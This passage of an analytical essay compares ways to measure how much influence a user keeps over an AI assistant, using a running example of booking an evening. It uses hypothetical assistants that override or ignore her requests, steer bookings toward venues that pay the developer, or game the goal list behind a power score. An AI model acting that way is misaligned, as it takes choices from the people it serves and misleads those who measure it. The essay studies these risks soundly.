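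On Carter and Kramer's view, this dependence leaves her only slightly worse off, because nobody is likely to close the road or cut her off. Depending on an equally reliable assistant would be no worse. But an assistant's reliability is harder to judge. An electricity company's past record is a fair guide to next year, whereas a developer can change how an assistant behaves with a single update.

Pettit and other defenders of non-domination reply that a person isn't free just because interference is improbable. If a society allows husbands to restrict their wives, a wife is subject to her husband's power even if he would never use it. Yet they can't require interference to be impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) points out that somebody could always stab someone out walking, so by that standard nobody would be free to walk down the street.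 Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner therefore require only that nobody can interfere with impunity.

This gives a reason to treat electricity and the assistant differently. An electricity company can't cut her off on a whim if it has to give notice and its customers can complain to a regulator. If the assistant's developer can change its behaviour overnight and owes her no explanation, she is at the developer's mercy however well it treats her. The difference lies in how she is protected, so the right to a human booking line, or an easy switch to another assistant, could put the assistant on the same footing as the power supply. But impunity is a matter of degree. Critics ask how many offenders a society has to punish before its people count as free, and note that some stabbings would happen even if every one led to prosecution.

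Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett proposed another test in 2019. People can ignore the possibility that someone will interfere if learning that this person isn't the kind to do so would change nobody's behaviour. If people learned that the electricity company would never cut off a customer out of spite, they would carry on as before. If they learned that one assistant would never steer bookings towards venues that pay its developer, many might switch to it, which suggests that they can't ignore the possibility that other assistants would. Critics discussed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reply that the test reintroduces probability, because people disregard a danger when they think it unlikely enough.

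In measuring guaranteed influence, this dispute is about which of the assistant's behaviours the minimum should cover. If it covers everything physically possible, it will be zero for nearly everyone and uninformative about assistants. It seems more useful to include only the behaviours that the law, the contract and the software's design allow, and to publish that list with the result. For the assistant that handles every booking, guaranteed influence is 0 bits if the list includes ignoring her and 3 bits if it includes only obeying her. The average is a reasonable alternative when there is a long record for estimating the probability of each behaviour, but few AI assistants have one.

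### What people can do once the AI is gone

Unassisted influence, which seems the easiest of the three quantities to establish, equals what the person could do before using the assistant only if that use leaves their own abilities unchanged. Oberman's accounting makes this assumption, and he lists it as a limitation because unused skills fade.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested how people perform after losing an AI assistant, in three randomised trials with a total of 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. In each trial, one group worked through a series of problems with a GPT-5 chatbot in a sidebar, while a control group worked without AI. The researchers then removed the chatbot and gave both groups the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their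 answers.

Two trials used fraction problems, starting with ones such as 5/6 − 1/3 and working up to three-step ones. The chatbot already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The third trial used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test.

In both fraction trials, people solved more problems than the control group while they had the chatbot and fewer after they lost access to it. The table shows the results for the final three problems. Cohen's d is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

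| Trial | People analysed | Solved: chatbot group, control | Cohen's d | Skipped: chatbot group, control | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57%, 74% | −0.45 | 20%, 11% | 0.27 |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71%, 77% | −0.20 | 10%, 7% | 0.10 |
| Reading | 168 | 76%, 89% | −0.42 | 8%, 1% | 0.42 |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could reach three by copying from the chatbot. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26 per cent of the control group and only 3 per cent of the chatbot group, so more weak participants remained among the chatbot users. In the second trial, the researchers screened everyone on three problems before the chatbot appeared, and the two groups then lost similar numbers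 of participants. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. It was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

Skipped fraction problems counted as wrong, and they account for about half of those 6 points. Someone who skips a problem may still be able to solve it, so part of the gap may be in willingness rather than ability. This distinction resembles the one between effective empowerment, which depends on what people do, and channel capacity, which depends on what they could do. The control group had also just attempted eleven problems unaided, so the chatbot users may have missed practice without losing any skill they had before.

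How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second trial, 61 per cent of the chatbot group said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, and did about as well as the control group. These groups had performed similarly on the screening problems. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so people who ask for answers may differ from people who ask for hints in other ways that affect the result.

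Each session lasted about 15 minutes, and participants got the final problems immediately after losing access to the chatbot. These trials therefore can't show whether the effect would last until the next day, or whether it would grow or fade over months of use. The researchers also didn't test a chatbot designed to withhold answers and teach.

Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that the woman's unassisted influence stays at 1 bit. After a year of letting the assistant make every booking, she might no longer know whom to phone, or might not bother. A researcher couldn't tell whether this had happened from her record before she had the assistant. They would have to take the assistant away from some users and compare them with similar people who had never had it, as Liu and colleagues did over a period of fifteen minutes.

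## Does counting attainable goals separate the two?

Channel capacity doesn't depend on whether anybody would want the results a person can bring about. Heitzig and Potham instead measure individual power, which is the logarithm of the effective number of goals a person could attain if they pursued them. A goal the person would attain only some of the time counts for less than one they would always attain.

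A goal here is a set of states in which the person would have what they wanted. "The quartet in the garden" is a set with one evening in it, and "anything in the garden" is a set with four. For each goal, the person has a capability C in the present state s:

- C(s) = 1 if the goal already holds in s.
- C(s) = 0 if everything is over and the goal does not hold.
- C(s) = γ · E[C(s′)] in all other cases.

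The last line takes the average capability over the possible next states s′ and multiplies it by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1. The average assumes that the person is pursuing this goal and that the assistant, which doesn't know the goal, follows its usual policy. If γ is 0.9 and the woman planning her evening could be sure of the garden in two steps, her capability for the garden is 0.81. Without discounting, capability is the probability that she would attain the goal. Heitzig and Potham give six axioms for capability. More than one formula satisfies them, and they chose the simplest.

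Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on a list:

individual power = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much reliability matters. Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty, and has no chance of attaining the others, has log₂ k bits of power whatever ζ is.

### Why reliable goals count for more

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from seven further axioms. One, neutrality, is that the content of the goals doesn't matter. Power must also rise whenever a goal becomes more attainable. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations must not affect which ranks higher, and adding an unattainable goal must change nothing. These four axioms imply that power depends on a sum to which each goal contributes some increasing function of its capability.

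A fifth axiom, on reliability, requires power to rise when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Suppose a person's capabilities for two goals change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3. Their sum stays at 1, which violates the axiom, while the sum of their squares rises from 0.52 to 0.58, which satisfies it. Each goal's contribution to power must therefore grow faster than the person's capability for that goal.

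The sixth axiom requires that delaying all goals equally not change how two situations rank. Only contributions of the form C^ζ satisfy this, because a common discount then multiplies every term by the same factor. For these to grow faster than C, ζ must be greater than 1. The logarithm comes from the seventh axiom, which requires a person's power over two independent matters to equal the sum of their power over each.

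The axioms don't determine how far above 1 to go. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, for symmetry. With 2 and k possible outcomes, a person who fully controls the outcome scores +log₂ k, one whose outcome is left to pure chance scores −log₂ k, and one whose outcome is fixed in advance scores zero.

The table treats each of the eight evenings as a goal and omits discounting. With the takeover assistant, the woman has a ½ chance of getting any evening she asks for, so the sum is 8 × ½ = 4 when ζ is 1 and 8 × ¼ = 2 when ζ is 2.

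| Situation | Power, ζ = 1 | Power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Obedient assistant | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Takeover assistant | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Ignoring assistant | 0 bits | −3 bits |
| Takeover assistant that always books the café | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Ignoring assistant that always books techno at the café | 0 bits | 0 bits |

When ζ is 1, these figures equal her channel capacities. Raising ζ to 2 lowers the takeover assistant's score by 1 bit, because that assistant makes every evening a gamble. The score then equals the one for having no assistant, even though she has gained three kinds of music and lost the choice of venue. She scores higher with the assistant if ζ is below 2 and higher alone if it is above 2. The exponent therefore sets how the two effects trade off, but the axioms don't tie it to how much she cares about either.

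The penalty also depends on the coin toss, not on the loss of control. If the takeover assistant always books the café, the woman has just as little say over the venue, but she can rely on getting the music she asks for there. Her score returns to 2 bits, and no choice of ζ lowers it. In these examples, individual power equals the variety of outcomes minus ζ times the uncertainty that her request leaves open. Capacity subtracts that uncertainty once, and a higher ζ gives it more weight, but a fixed booking leaves no uncertainty to subtract.

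### From attainable goals to channel capacity

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to capacity through a third quantity, goal revelation. This is the mutual information between the goal a person pursues and what then happens, or how much somebody who watched events unfold could learn about what the person was after. They prove that

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ capacity

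The proof of the first step imagines an observer who guesses that people wanted whatever they got. Suppose there are N equally likely goals, and no course of events fulfils two of them. The guess is right whenever the person attains the goal, which on average happens with a probability of at least 2^(individual power)/N. A result called Fano's inequality then limits how uncertain an observer can be who guesses wrong with probability e:

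remaining uncertainty ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(N − 1)

Here h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. This term covers the uncertainty about whether the guess was wrong, and the second term covers the uncertainty about which other goal was the true one if the guess was wrong. Subtracting this limit from log₂ N, the initial uncertainty, gives the floor. With the takeover assistant, the observer picks the right goal out of eight half the time, so the floor is 3 − 1 − ½ log₂ 7, or about 0.60 bits.

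Directed information sums, over time steps, how much the person's actions so far help to predict the next state beyond what earlier states already showed. Because a goal can affect the world only through what the person does, directed information equals the goal revelation plus whatever the actions contribute that the goal doesn't explain, such as hesitation or experiment. This extra contribution can't be negative, so directed information is at least as large as the goal revelation, which proves the second step.

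Ordinary mutual information would not work in this step, because people also react to events. Suppose somebody hopes for either sun or rain, has no effect on the weather, and says "good" or "bad" when they see it. An observer could learn nothing about what the person hoped for from the weather alone, but could work it out with certainty from the weather and the remark together.

The last step holds for the same reason that effective empowerment can't exceed capacity: the maximum covers the person's real behaviour too.

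The next table applies the chain to the woman's evening, with ζ at 1. All eight evenings are equally likely to be her goal, and she always picks or asks for as much of it as she can. Directed information equals goal revelation here because her goal determines everything she does. The last two columns divide the part of her goal that remains hidden, using a split that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove. Some of it stays hidden because different goals lead her to act the same way, and the rest because different actions lead to the same results.

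| Situation | Floor | Goal revelation | Capacity | Hidden: same actions | Hidden: same results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.08 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Obedient assistant | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Takeover assistant | 0.60 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Ignoring assistant | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |

The hidden parts nearly capture the distinction between options and influence. When she is alone, her taste in music stays hidden because she has no way to act on it. With the takeover assistant, she asks for a venue, but her request has no effect. This distinction holds only while she keeps asking. Once she learns that the assistant ignores her choice of venue and she stops mentioning it, the 1 bit moves from the last column to the one before it, although the assistant hasn't changed.

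### Nine bits of useless control

Each quantity in the chain can be high while the one before it is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this for capacity with an example in which a person stands in a hall that has four adjoining rooms and a board of seven switches. Every goal the person might have is to be in a particular room. An assistant can either make the switches work and keep the doors shut, or open the doors and freeze the switches. The person has three moves.

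With the board, the person can flip one of seven switches or do nothing on each of three moves, so there are 8³ = 512 courses of events, and the capacity is 9 bits. With the doors open, the person can enter any of four rooms on the first, second or third move, or never enter one. That makes 13 courses of events, and the capacity is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised capacity would choose the board and keep the person in the hall. Goal revelation would then be zero instead of 2 bits, and the person could attain none of the four goals instead of all of them.

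Capacity still favours the board if we count only final states instead of whole courses of events. The board can end up in 64 arrangements (6 bits) and the person in five places (2.32 bits). Adding switches widens the gap without limit on either way of counting, and adding moves does so if whole courses of events count. The pushable box in Klyubin and colleagues' grid raised empowerment for the same reason, but unlike the board, it took nothing away.

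Individual power gets this case right. It gives 2 bits for the open doors and minus infinity for the board, because the logarithm of zero is taken as minus infinity. Capacity would also get it right if it covered only where the person ends up. But someone would first have to decide to count rooms and ignore switches, and a list of goals is one way to record that decision.

### Getting what somebody else would have wanted

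Goal revelation fails in a different way. In another example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has two possible goals. An interface delivers the right one nine times in ten, and its failures look the same for both goals, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the interface so that requesting either goal produces the other's result, an observer who knows about the rewiring can still infer the person's goal from the result. Goal revelation therefore stays at 0.9 bits. But the person never gets what they want, so individual power, which was 0.85 bits with ζ at 1, drops to minus infinity, and the floor drops from 0.53 bits to zero.

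Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) give an everyday example in *First Contact*. If someone shuffles the keys on a keyboard, each key still types exactly one character, so just as much information passes from the typist's commands to the screen. To favour intuitive interfaces, they add a second term to the score, the information that passes from the situation to the user's commands. They assume that people give more erratic commands when an interface confuses them. Across 540,000 recorded examples of people typing, steering simulated robots and playing games, the combined score had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with success at the task, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the assumption would fail for someone who pressed the wrong keys on the shuffled keyboard without becoming more erratic.

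Individual power doesn't need this assumption about confusion, but it does assume that the person in the rewired example keeps making the same requests. Anyone who noticed the swap could ask for the opposite and get the right result nine times in ten. Capacity accounts for that possibility, so it stays at 0.9 bits. An individual power score of minus infinity therefore describes someone who hasn't noticed the swap or who gets only one attempt. Capacity is the better measure for a user who could quickly learn to reverse their requests.

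### How often the measures agree

Both examples are extreme by design. To see what happens in ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person chose once among eight actions, each of which could lead to five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the person always chose the action most likely to attain their goal.

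The chain held in all 50,000 states. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. In 57.8 per cent of environments, the same state out of 50 had both the highest capacity and the highest goal revelation. The state with the highest goal revelation also had the highest floor in 41.8 per cent of environments. Since the floor here always rises with individual power, that state also had the highest individual power in the same 41.8 per cent.

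Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this agreement to a coin flip, but that understates it, because two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best one only 2 per cent of the time. Near misses were also common, and on average the state with the highest floor had more goal revelation than 96 per cent of the states in its environment. But the simulation had no useless switches or rewired requests, and agreement fell as the number of actions and goals grew. A designer choosing among fairly ordinary assistants might lose little by using the wrong measure, but one training an assistant to maximise the measure has more reason to worry, because the training may lead it to the exceptional cases.

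Individual power averaged 1.23 bits in the simulation, more than twice the capacity. This doesn't contradict the chain, which requires only the floor to stay below capacity. Suppose that three times in four, an assistant books the venue the woman asks for. With ζ at 1, her power over the venue is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits, while her capacity is 0.19 bits. The two scales agree when she has complete control or none, but in between, a figure from one means little on the other.

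### Goals that come true anyway

With the eight evenings as goals, individual power was zero or negative for the ignoring assistants, as a measure of influence should be, but this result depends on which goals are listed. The failure described below and the conditions that prevent it are newly derived here and have not been published.

A person might want techno at either venue, or the garden with any music. It seems natural to add the two venues and the four kinds of music to the list as separate goals, making 14 in total. The assistant that ignores the woman and always books techno at the café then fulfils three goals with one booking: techno at the café, techno, and the café. Her capability for each is 1, so her power is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, although nothing she does makes any difference.

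In general, if an assistant fulfils K goals whatever the person does, and no others, the person scores log₂ K bits of power but has no influence. Using ζ to favour reliable goals doesn't change the score, because these goals are certain to be fulfilled and 1^ζ is 1 for every ζ. A designer could raise the score by steering everyone towards whichever outcome fits the most goal descriptions. Lukes and Haglund report that Barry defined power as an ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, and by that definition the woman's 1.58 bits are all luck.

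The problem disappears if no course of events can fulfil two goals. Suppose again that the person has no influence, so each goal g comes about with some probability q(g), whichever goal the person pursues. The goals exclude one another, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. A capability can't exceed q(g), and raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power of at least 1 can't increase it. Therefore

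Σ C^ζ ≤ Σ q(g) ≤ 1

and individual power is at most log₂ 1, which is zero. With such a list, a score above zero is proof of some influence.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume such a list for the floor in their chain. When a person might reach several goals in turn, only the first counts. They also derive a second floor for overlapping goals, based on comparing how often people succeed with how often they would by chance.

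Heitzig and Potham allow goals to overlap, but they require coverage, meaning that every state must belong to at least one goal. Coverage makes overlap hard to avoid. The present state, in which nothing is booked yet, must fulfil a goal. The woman has already attained that goal, and any evening that follows fulfils another. Adding a goal for the unbooked state to the original eight evenings gives her log₂ 2 = 1 bit, even with the assistant that always books techno at the café. If coverage holds and no course of events may fulfil two goals, nobody can have more than 0 bits, because the goal that the present state fulfils excludes all the others.

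The effect grows if every state counts as a goal, a possibility that Heitzig and Potham discuss in an appendix. A passenger locked in a train with seven stations to go will pass through each of them, and passing through a station counts as attaining it. Without discounting, the passenger has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power, as much as the woman has with her obedient assistant.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) described an earlier version of the measure and suggested a list of goals in which each course of events fulfils exactly one. They noted that a person who can't influence a fixed outcome then scores zero. The later proof of the formula for individual power uses coverage only to ensure that at least one goal has a capability above zero. The earlier kind of list ensures this too, as long as the person picks the best action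 for each goal. Replacing coverage with the exactly-one-goal requirement would therefore fix the problem with little loss to the theory.

Overlap between goals need not cause harm in practice. In a small gridworld experiment in the same 2025 paper, every open square was a possible goal, so a walk across the grid fulfilled several. In all five training runs, a robot trained to increase the person's power learned to fetch a key, unlock the door that blocked the person's way, and step aside. Opening the door gave the person real choices, and the robot had no easier way to fulfil goals on the person's behalf, whereas an assistant that manages someone's diary often will.

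### One list for each domain

Even with a sound list, introducing the takeover assistant where there was none raises the total or leaves it unchanged, depending on ζ. But one way to divide the total may be to use the seventh axiom, which makes power over independent matters add up. In the woman's case, the venue and the music are independent, so one can score each on its own list of mutually exclusive goals.

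| Situation | Venue, ζ = 1 | Music, ζ = 1 | Venue, ζ = 2 | Music, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Obedient assistant | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Takeover assistant | 0 bits | 2 bits | −1 bit | 2 bits |
| Ignoring assistant | 0 bits | 0 bits | −1 bit | −2 bits |
| Takeover assistant that always books the café | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

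The loss in the prior domain and the gain in the added domain now appear separately. With ζ at 1, the figures match those from the chain rule. Zero also has a precise meaning in that case, provided that the list covers every possible outcome, there is no discounting, and the person always picks the best action. The measure then sums the highest probability she could achieve for each outcome. If she took the same action every time, the probabilities would add up to exactly 1, so the sum can exceed 1 only if a different action makes some outcome more likely. The score is therefore zero if she has no influence and positive if she has any.

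That equivalence fails when ζ is 2. The two takeover assistants give her equally little influence over the venue, but one scores −1 and the other 0. The −1 includes a penalty for her not knowing where she will spend the evening. She may care about that uncertainty, but it is a third effect, and a single score for the venue mixes it with her loss of influence. A ζ of 1 seems better for telling options and influence apart, even though it breaks the reliability axiom.

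### What the measure needs

Individual power takes account of what people might want, but it needs two things that capacity doesn't. One is a list of goals. As in a count of reachable states, a subject counts for more if it is divided more finely. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list can distort the measure, by mistake or through manipulation, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an assistant rewarded for the score can game the choice of goals. An assistant that wrote its own list could include ten kinds of music and leave out the garden. Someone other than the assistant should therefore finalize the list before the assistant is built or measured.

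The other is a model of how the person would pursue each goal, including goals they don't have. This can be an advantage, because the model can include the person's mistakes. Suppose the woman says the wrong thing one time in ten, and γ is 0.99. In Heitzig and Potham's example of an order that can't be undone, asking her once to confirm the order raises her capability from 0.89 to about 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly. An assistant that maximised capacity would have no reason to ask.

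The same allowance can lead to odd advice. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who sometimes picks the wrong item from a menu, and does so more often as the menu gets longer. The best number of items is about

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

where β measures how reliably the person chooses. They present this as a safeguard against overwhelming people. With β at 3 and ζ at 2, the best menu has 19 items. But the same model implies that the person would then pick the wrong item 47 per cent of the time. With four items the error rate would be 13 per cent, and many people might prefer that, but the score is lower.

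The result also holds only for the person in the model. If the woman has never asked for techno, a researcher has to assume how she would try to get it and can't check that assumption against her past evenings.

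## When do logs show that the person made the difference?

Channel capacity and individual power both depend on what would happen if the woman planning her evening acted differently, but an assistant's log contains only what happened. An entry might include her request, the assistant's suggestion, whether she accepted or edited it, the bookings the assistant made, and perhaps where she spent the evening. If she has never asked for techno, nobody can tell from the log whether the assistant would have arranged it. The log also leaves out the evenings she would have planned without the assistant over the same months, which are needed for comparison. Her diaries from before she used the assistant may help a little, but she may have moved house or made new friends since.

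### Influence she used and influence she had

Because of the untried requests, a log can at best show her exercised influence, which is how much her actual choices affected the outcome. Her available influence also includes choices she could have made but didn't. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) relate this distinction to mutual information, which measures "factual" influence, and channel capacity, which measures "potential" influence, when one variable affects another and nothing else links them. They prefer mutual information as a measure of causal strength because capacity also depends on the effects of actions that people rarely or never take, which are hard to estimate from sparse data. Passive observation can't reveal the effect of a combination of causes that never occurs, even if we know exactly which variables affect which.

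That preference has the same drawback as effective empowerment when used to judge an assistant. Both give little weight to a choice that the woman rarely makes but may care about most.

A gap between available and exercised influence is not a bad sign in itself. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this gap the capacity margin, and note that a person with N possible goals never needs more than log₂ N bits of influence to pursue them. If the woman only ever wants one of two evenings, she will use at most 1 of the 3 bits that the obedient assistant gives her. An analyst who found 1 bit in her log would be wrong to conclude that the assistant was withholding the other two.

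### Two assistants with the same log

In the earlier example, the assistant suggests a venue each week, the woman always accepts, and the assistant books it. If the assistant chooses between the café and the garden by tossing a coin, the mutual information between her choice A and the venue V is 1 bit, the maximum for two venues.

But anyone who has seen the suggestion P already knows what she will choose and where the evening will be. Her choice adds no information about the location, so I(A;V|P) is zero.

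Neither figure shows whether she could have changed the venue, which depends on what the assistant would have done if she had refused its suggestion. If it would have booked the other venue, she had 1 bit of available influence, because she could have ignored the suggestions and chosen for herself. If it would have booked its own suggestion anyway, she had none.

| Quantity | Assistant that would honour a refusal | Assistant that would ignore a refusal |
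|---|---|---|
| Match between her choice and the venue, I(A;V) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| What her choice adds to the suggestion, I(A;V\|P) | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Available influence over the venue | 1 bit | 0 bits |

These two assistants produce identical logs. The match of 1 bit means only that her choices and the venues vary together. The zero below it means she always followed the suggestions, so none of the variation in venue came from her. Only the last row describes what she could have done, and it can't be calculated from a log without refusals.

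Reporting the zero as her true influence would repeat the problem with Douer and Meyer's formula, which also gives zero to anyone who always follows advice. Janzing and colleagues explain that this happens because, when one variable is a copy of another, conditioning on the original always gives zero, even if the copy strongly affects the outcome. With the assistant that honours refusals, her answer copies the suggestion but still decides the venue.

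Even a few refusals would help. If she refused one evening in ten, I(A;V|P) would rise to about 0.47 bits with an assistant that complied and stay at zero with one that ignored her. But people who like their assistant may rarely refuse. If she refuses one week in a hundred on average, there is a 59 per cent chance that a year's log contains no refusals. Any refusals in the log may also come from unusual evenings, such as when a friend is visiting, and the assistant might behave differently on an ordinary one.

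### Splitting the total by direction

Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't distinguish a woman who directs her assistant from one who follows it. A log with timestamps has more to offer, because a message can't affect anything that came before it. Directed information, one of the steps between goal revelation and capacity, makes use of this order. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace the idea to Hans Marko, who applied it to the behaviour of two monkeys, and the present definition to James Massey in 1990:

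I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) = Σ I(X₁…Xᵢ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁)

X and Y are the messages two parties send over n steps. The sum has one term for each step, which measures how much the messages in X so far improve a prediction of the next message in Y that already uses the earlier messages in Y.

If X speaks first at each step, only Y's earlier messages can have affected what X says, so the flow in the other direction leaves out Y's latest message. With that adjustment, the two flows add up to the mutual information. This is the conservation law of Massey and Massey (2005), in *Conservation of mutual and directed information*:

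I(Xⁿ; Yⁿ) = I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) + I(Yⁿ⁻¹ → Xⁿ)

In a two-step example, suppose the woman names the café half the time and the garden half the time. The assistant then suggests folk half the time and techno half the time, regardless of which venue she named. She accepts the suggestion, and the assistant books that music at her venue.

| Flow | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From her to the assistant | 0 bits | 1 bit (the booking follows her choice of venue) | 1 bit |
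| From the assistant to her | 0 bits | 1 bit (her reply follows its choice of music) | 1 bit |
| Both together | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Someone who computed only the mutual information might credit her with both bits. Splitting it by direction attributes the venue to her and the music to the assistant. For the woman who accepts every suggested venue, the split is 0 bits from her to the assistant and 1 bit from the assistant to her.

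This works only if the log includes the suggestions. If the developer kept only her replies and the bookings, the same formula would give 1 bit per week from her to the assistant and zero bits from the assistant to her.

### Influence and openness

Massey's definition requires two sequences of equal length that start together. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) extend it to any stretch of one sequence and any stretch of the other, taking account of what happened before. They prove that a conservation law still holds. With their version, a researcher could measure how far an assistant's suggestions in March affected a user's requests in June.

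They also define an agent's plasticity, or openness to influence, as the information that flows from what it observes to what it does. When two agents interact, each one's actions are the other's observations. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's influence on Bob therefore equals Bob's openness to Alice.

It follows from the conservation law that the two compete:

influence + openness ≤ m

Here m is the most information that the agent's actions could carry or the most that its observations could carry, whichever is smaller. In the two-step example, the woman sends two messages with two possible contents each, so m is 2 bits. She used 1 bit to direct the assistant and 1 bit to follow it. To direct it on both matters, she would have had to name the music regardless of what it suggested.

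Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each of which has a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can respond to the light but can't control it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse sees only changes it caused. In the rooms in between, the light depends partly on the lever and partly on chance.

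People can take advice without giving up power. The limit applies only to the influence that a particular agent and its surroundings actually exert on each other, so a woman who has followed a hundred suggestions may still be free to refuse the next one. The limit also covers only one pair of time intervals. The assistant could tell her on Monday which musicians are free, and she could tell it on Friday which of them to book.

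*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) followed this up with a method for finding the behaviour that maximises openness. In the first test, a simulated world with two states and two actions, the agent ended with about 0.92 bits of openness and 0 bits of influence. Its influence was zero because it followed a fixed rule for which action to take in each state, so knowing the action added nothing to knowing the state. Yet in one of the two states, its action completely determined what came next, so it had influence available but, by this measure, exercised none. In a larger world, the agent headed for a room in which it moved at random whatever it did, and avoided one in which it could walk freely. Maximising openness in this sense is therefore a poor way to learn from good advice, because random noise counts as something to respond to.

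Conversely, the directed information from an assistant to its users can be zero even when the assistant steers them. A developer could have the assistant send every user to the same café every night. Its suggestions would never vary, so they would carry no information. Abel and colleagues show that an agent always has zero openness to surroundings that follow a deterministic rule.

### Why the direction of flow does not prove causation

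Suppose the woman checks the weather forecast and asks for the garden whenever the forecast is fine. Her assistant ignores her requests but checks the same forecast and books the garden on the same days. Her request always comes before the booking and always matches it. If the forecast is fine on half the days, independently from day to day, the directed information from her requests to the assistant's bookings is 1 bit a day, even though she has no influence on them. Tsur and colleagues use the same structure, a common cause copied into two variables, to show how observation and intervention can disagree. If somebody else had set her requests by tossing a coin, they would have matched the bookings only by chance.

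The measure can also miss real effects. Janzing and colleagues discuss a pair of processes that copy each other. Suppose the assistant books the venue the woman requested the week before, and she requests the venue it booked the week before. After the second week, past bookings predict every later one, so her requests add nothing to the prediction and the measured flow stops. But if she changed a single request, every second later booking would be different.

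Directed information rests on causal quantities under the right conditions. Drawing on Raginsky's *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus* (2011), Tsur and colleagues consider a model in which nothing outside the two sequences affects both of them. The step-by-step probabilities in the definition then match those an experimenter would get by setting one party's messages. The average gap between observing the person's messages and setting them equals the information that flows back to her from the assistant.

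Raginsky gives a condition under which recording an outside cause, such as the forecast, is enough to show whether the person made the difference. An analyst would then compare fine days on which she asked for the garden with fine days on which she asked for the café. But she never asks for the café on a fine day, so the analyst couldn't make this comparison even if the log recorded the weather.

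Researchers disagree about how much this connection achieves. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2019) argues that directed information lacks clear assumptions and guarantees about when it correctly reflects the flow of a particular message. The online notes *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021) express doubt that such measures deal with common causes at all, but acknowledge that Raginsky's paper weakens this doubt. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) treats it as well established that measuring a causal effect requires some intervention on its source. Requiring an intervention seems safest for the woman's assistant, because no developer can record everything that might affect both her requests and its bookings.

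### Experiments that supply the missing comparison

Researchers can randomise access to an assistant, either by giving it to only some volunteers or by taking it away from some existing users. Randomisation makes the groups similar at the start, so a later difference between them estimates the effect of having the assistant. Liu and colleagues used this method to test how well people performed unaided after losing access to a chatbot. This approach requires that one person's access doesn't affect another's results. If assistants reserve every free restaurant table in town, people without an assistant will seem worse off than they would be if nobody had one. The people who drop out must also be similar in both groups, or the researchers must be able to correct for the difference.

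Randomly withholding or altering suggestions can show whether they change what a person does. For example, the software can toss a coin each evening and show a suggestion only on heads. Suppose that whenever an assistant makes a suggestion, it tells a woman to visit the garden, and she accepts. If she also goes there on every evening without a suggestion, the assistant has probably just learned her taste. If she goes on only half of those evenings, the suggestions are changing her choice about half the time. Acceptance rates are the same in both cases. Without the coin toss, directed information can't detect the steering either, because the suggestion never varies.

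Randomly changing which venue the assistant suggests would similarly measure its influence on her. But to measure her influence on the booking, researchers have to vary what she does. They could ask volunteers to refuse the suggestion whenever a coin lands tails, then see what the assistant books. This would distinguish the two assistants whose logs were identical.

Experiments that switch suggestions on and off for the same person assume that one evening's treatment doesn't affect the next. But an assistant that sometimes stays silent may seem more trustworthy when it does speak, or it may seem less reliable. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment on this kind of carry-over, in which participants made eight decisions with an AI adviser. The adviser either always gave advice or sometimes abstained in the first six decisions, and the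 researchers measured how readily participants accepted its advice in the last two. Researchers who are concerned about carry-over can assign each person to a single treatment throughout, but they will need more participants.

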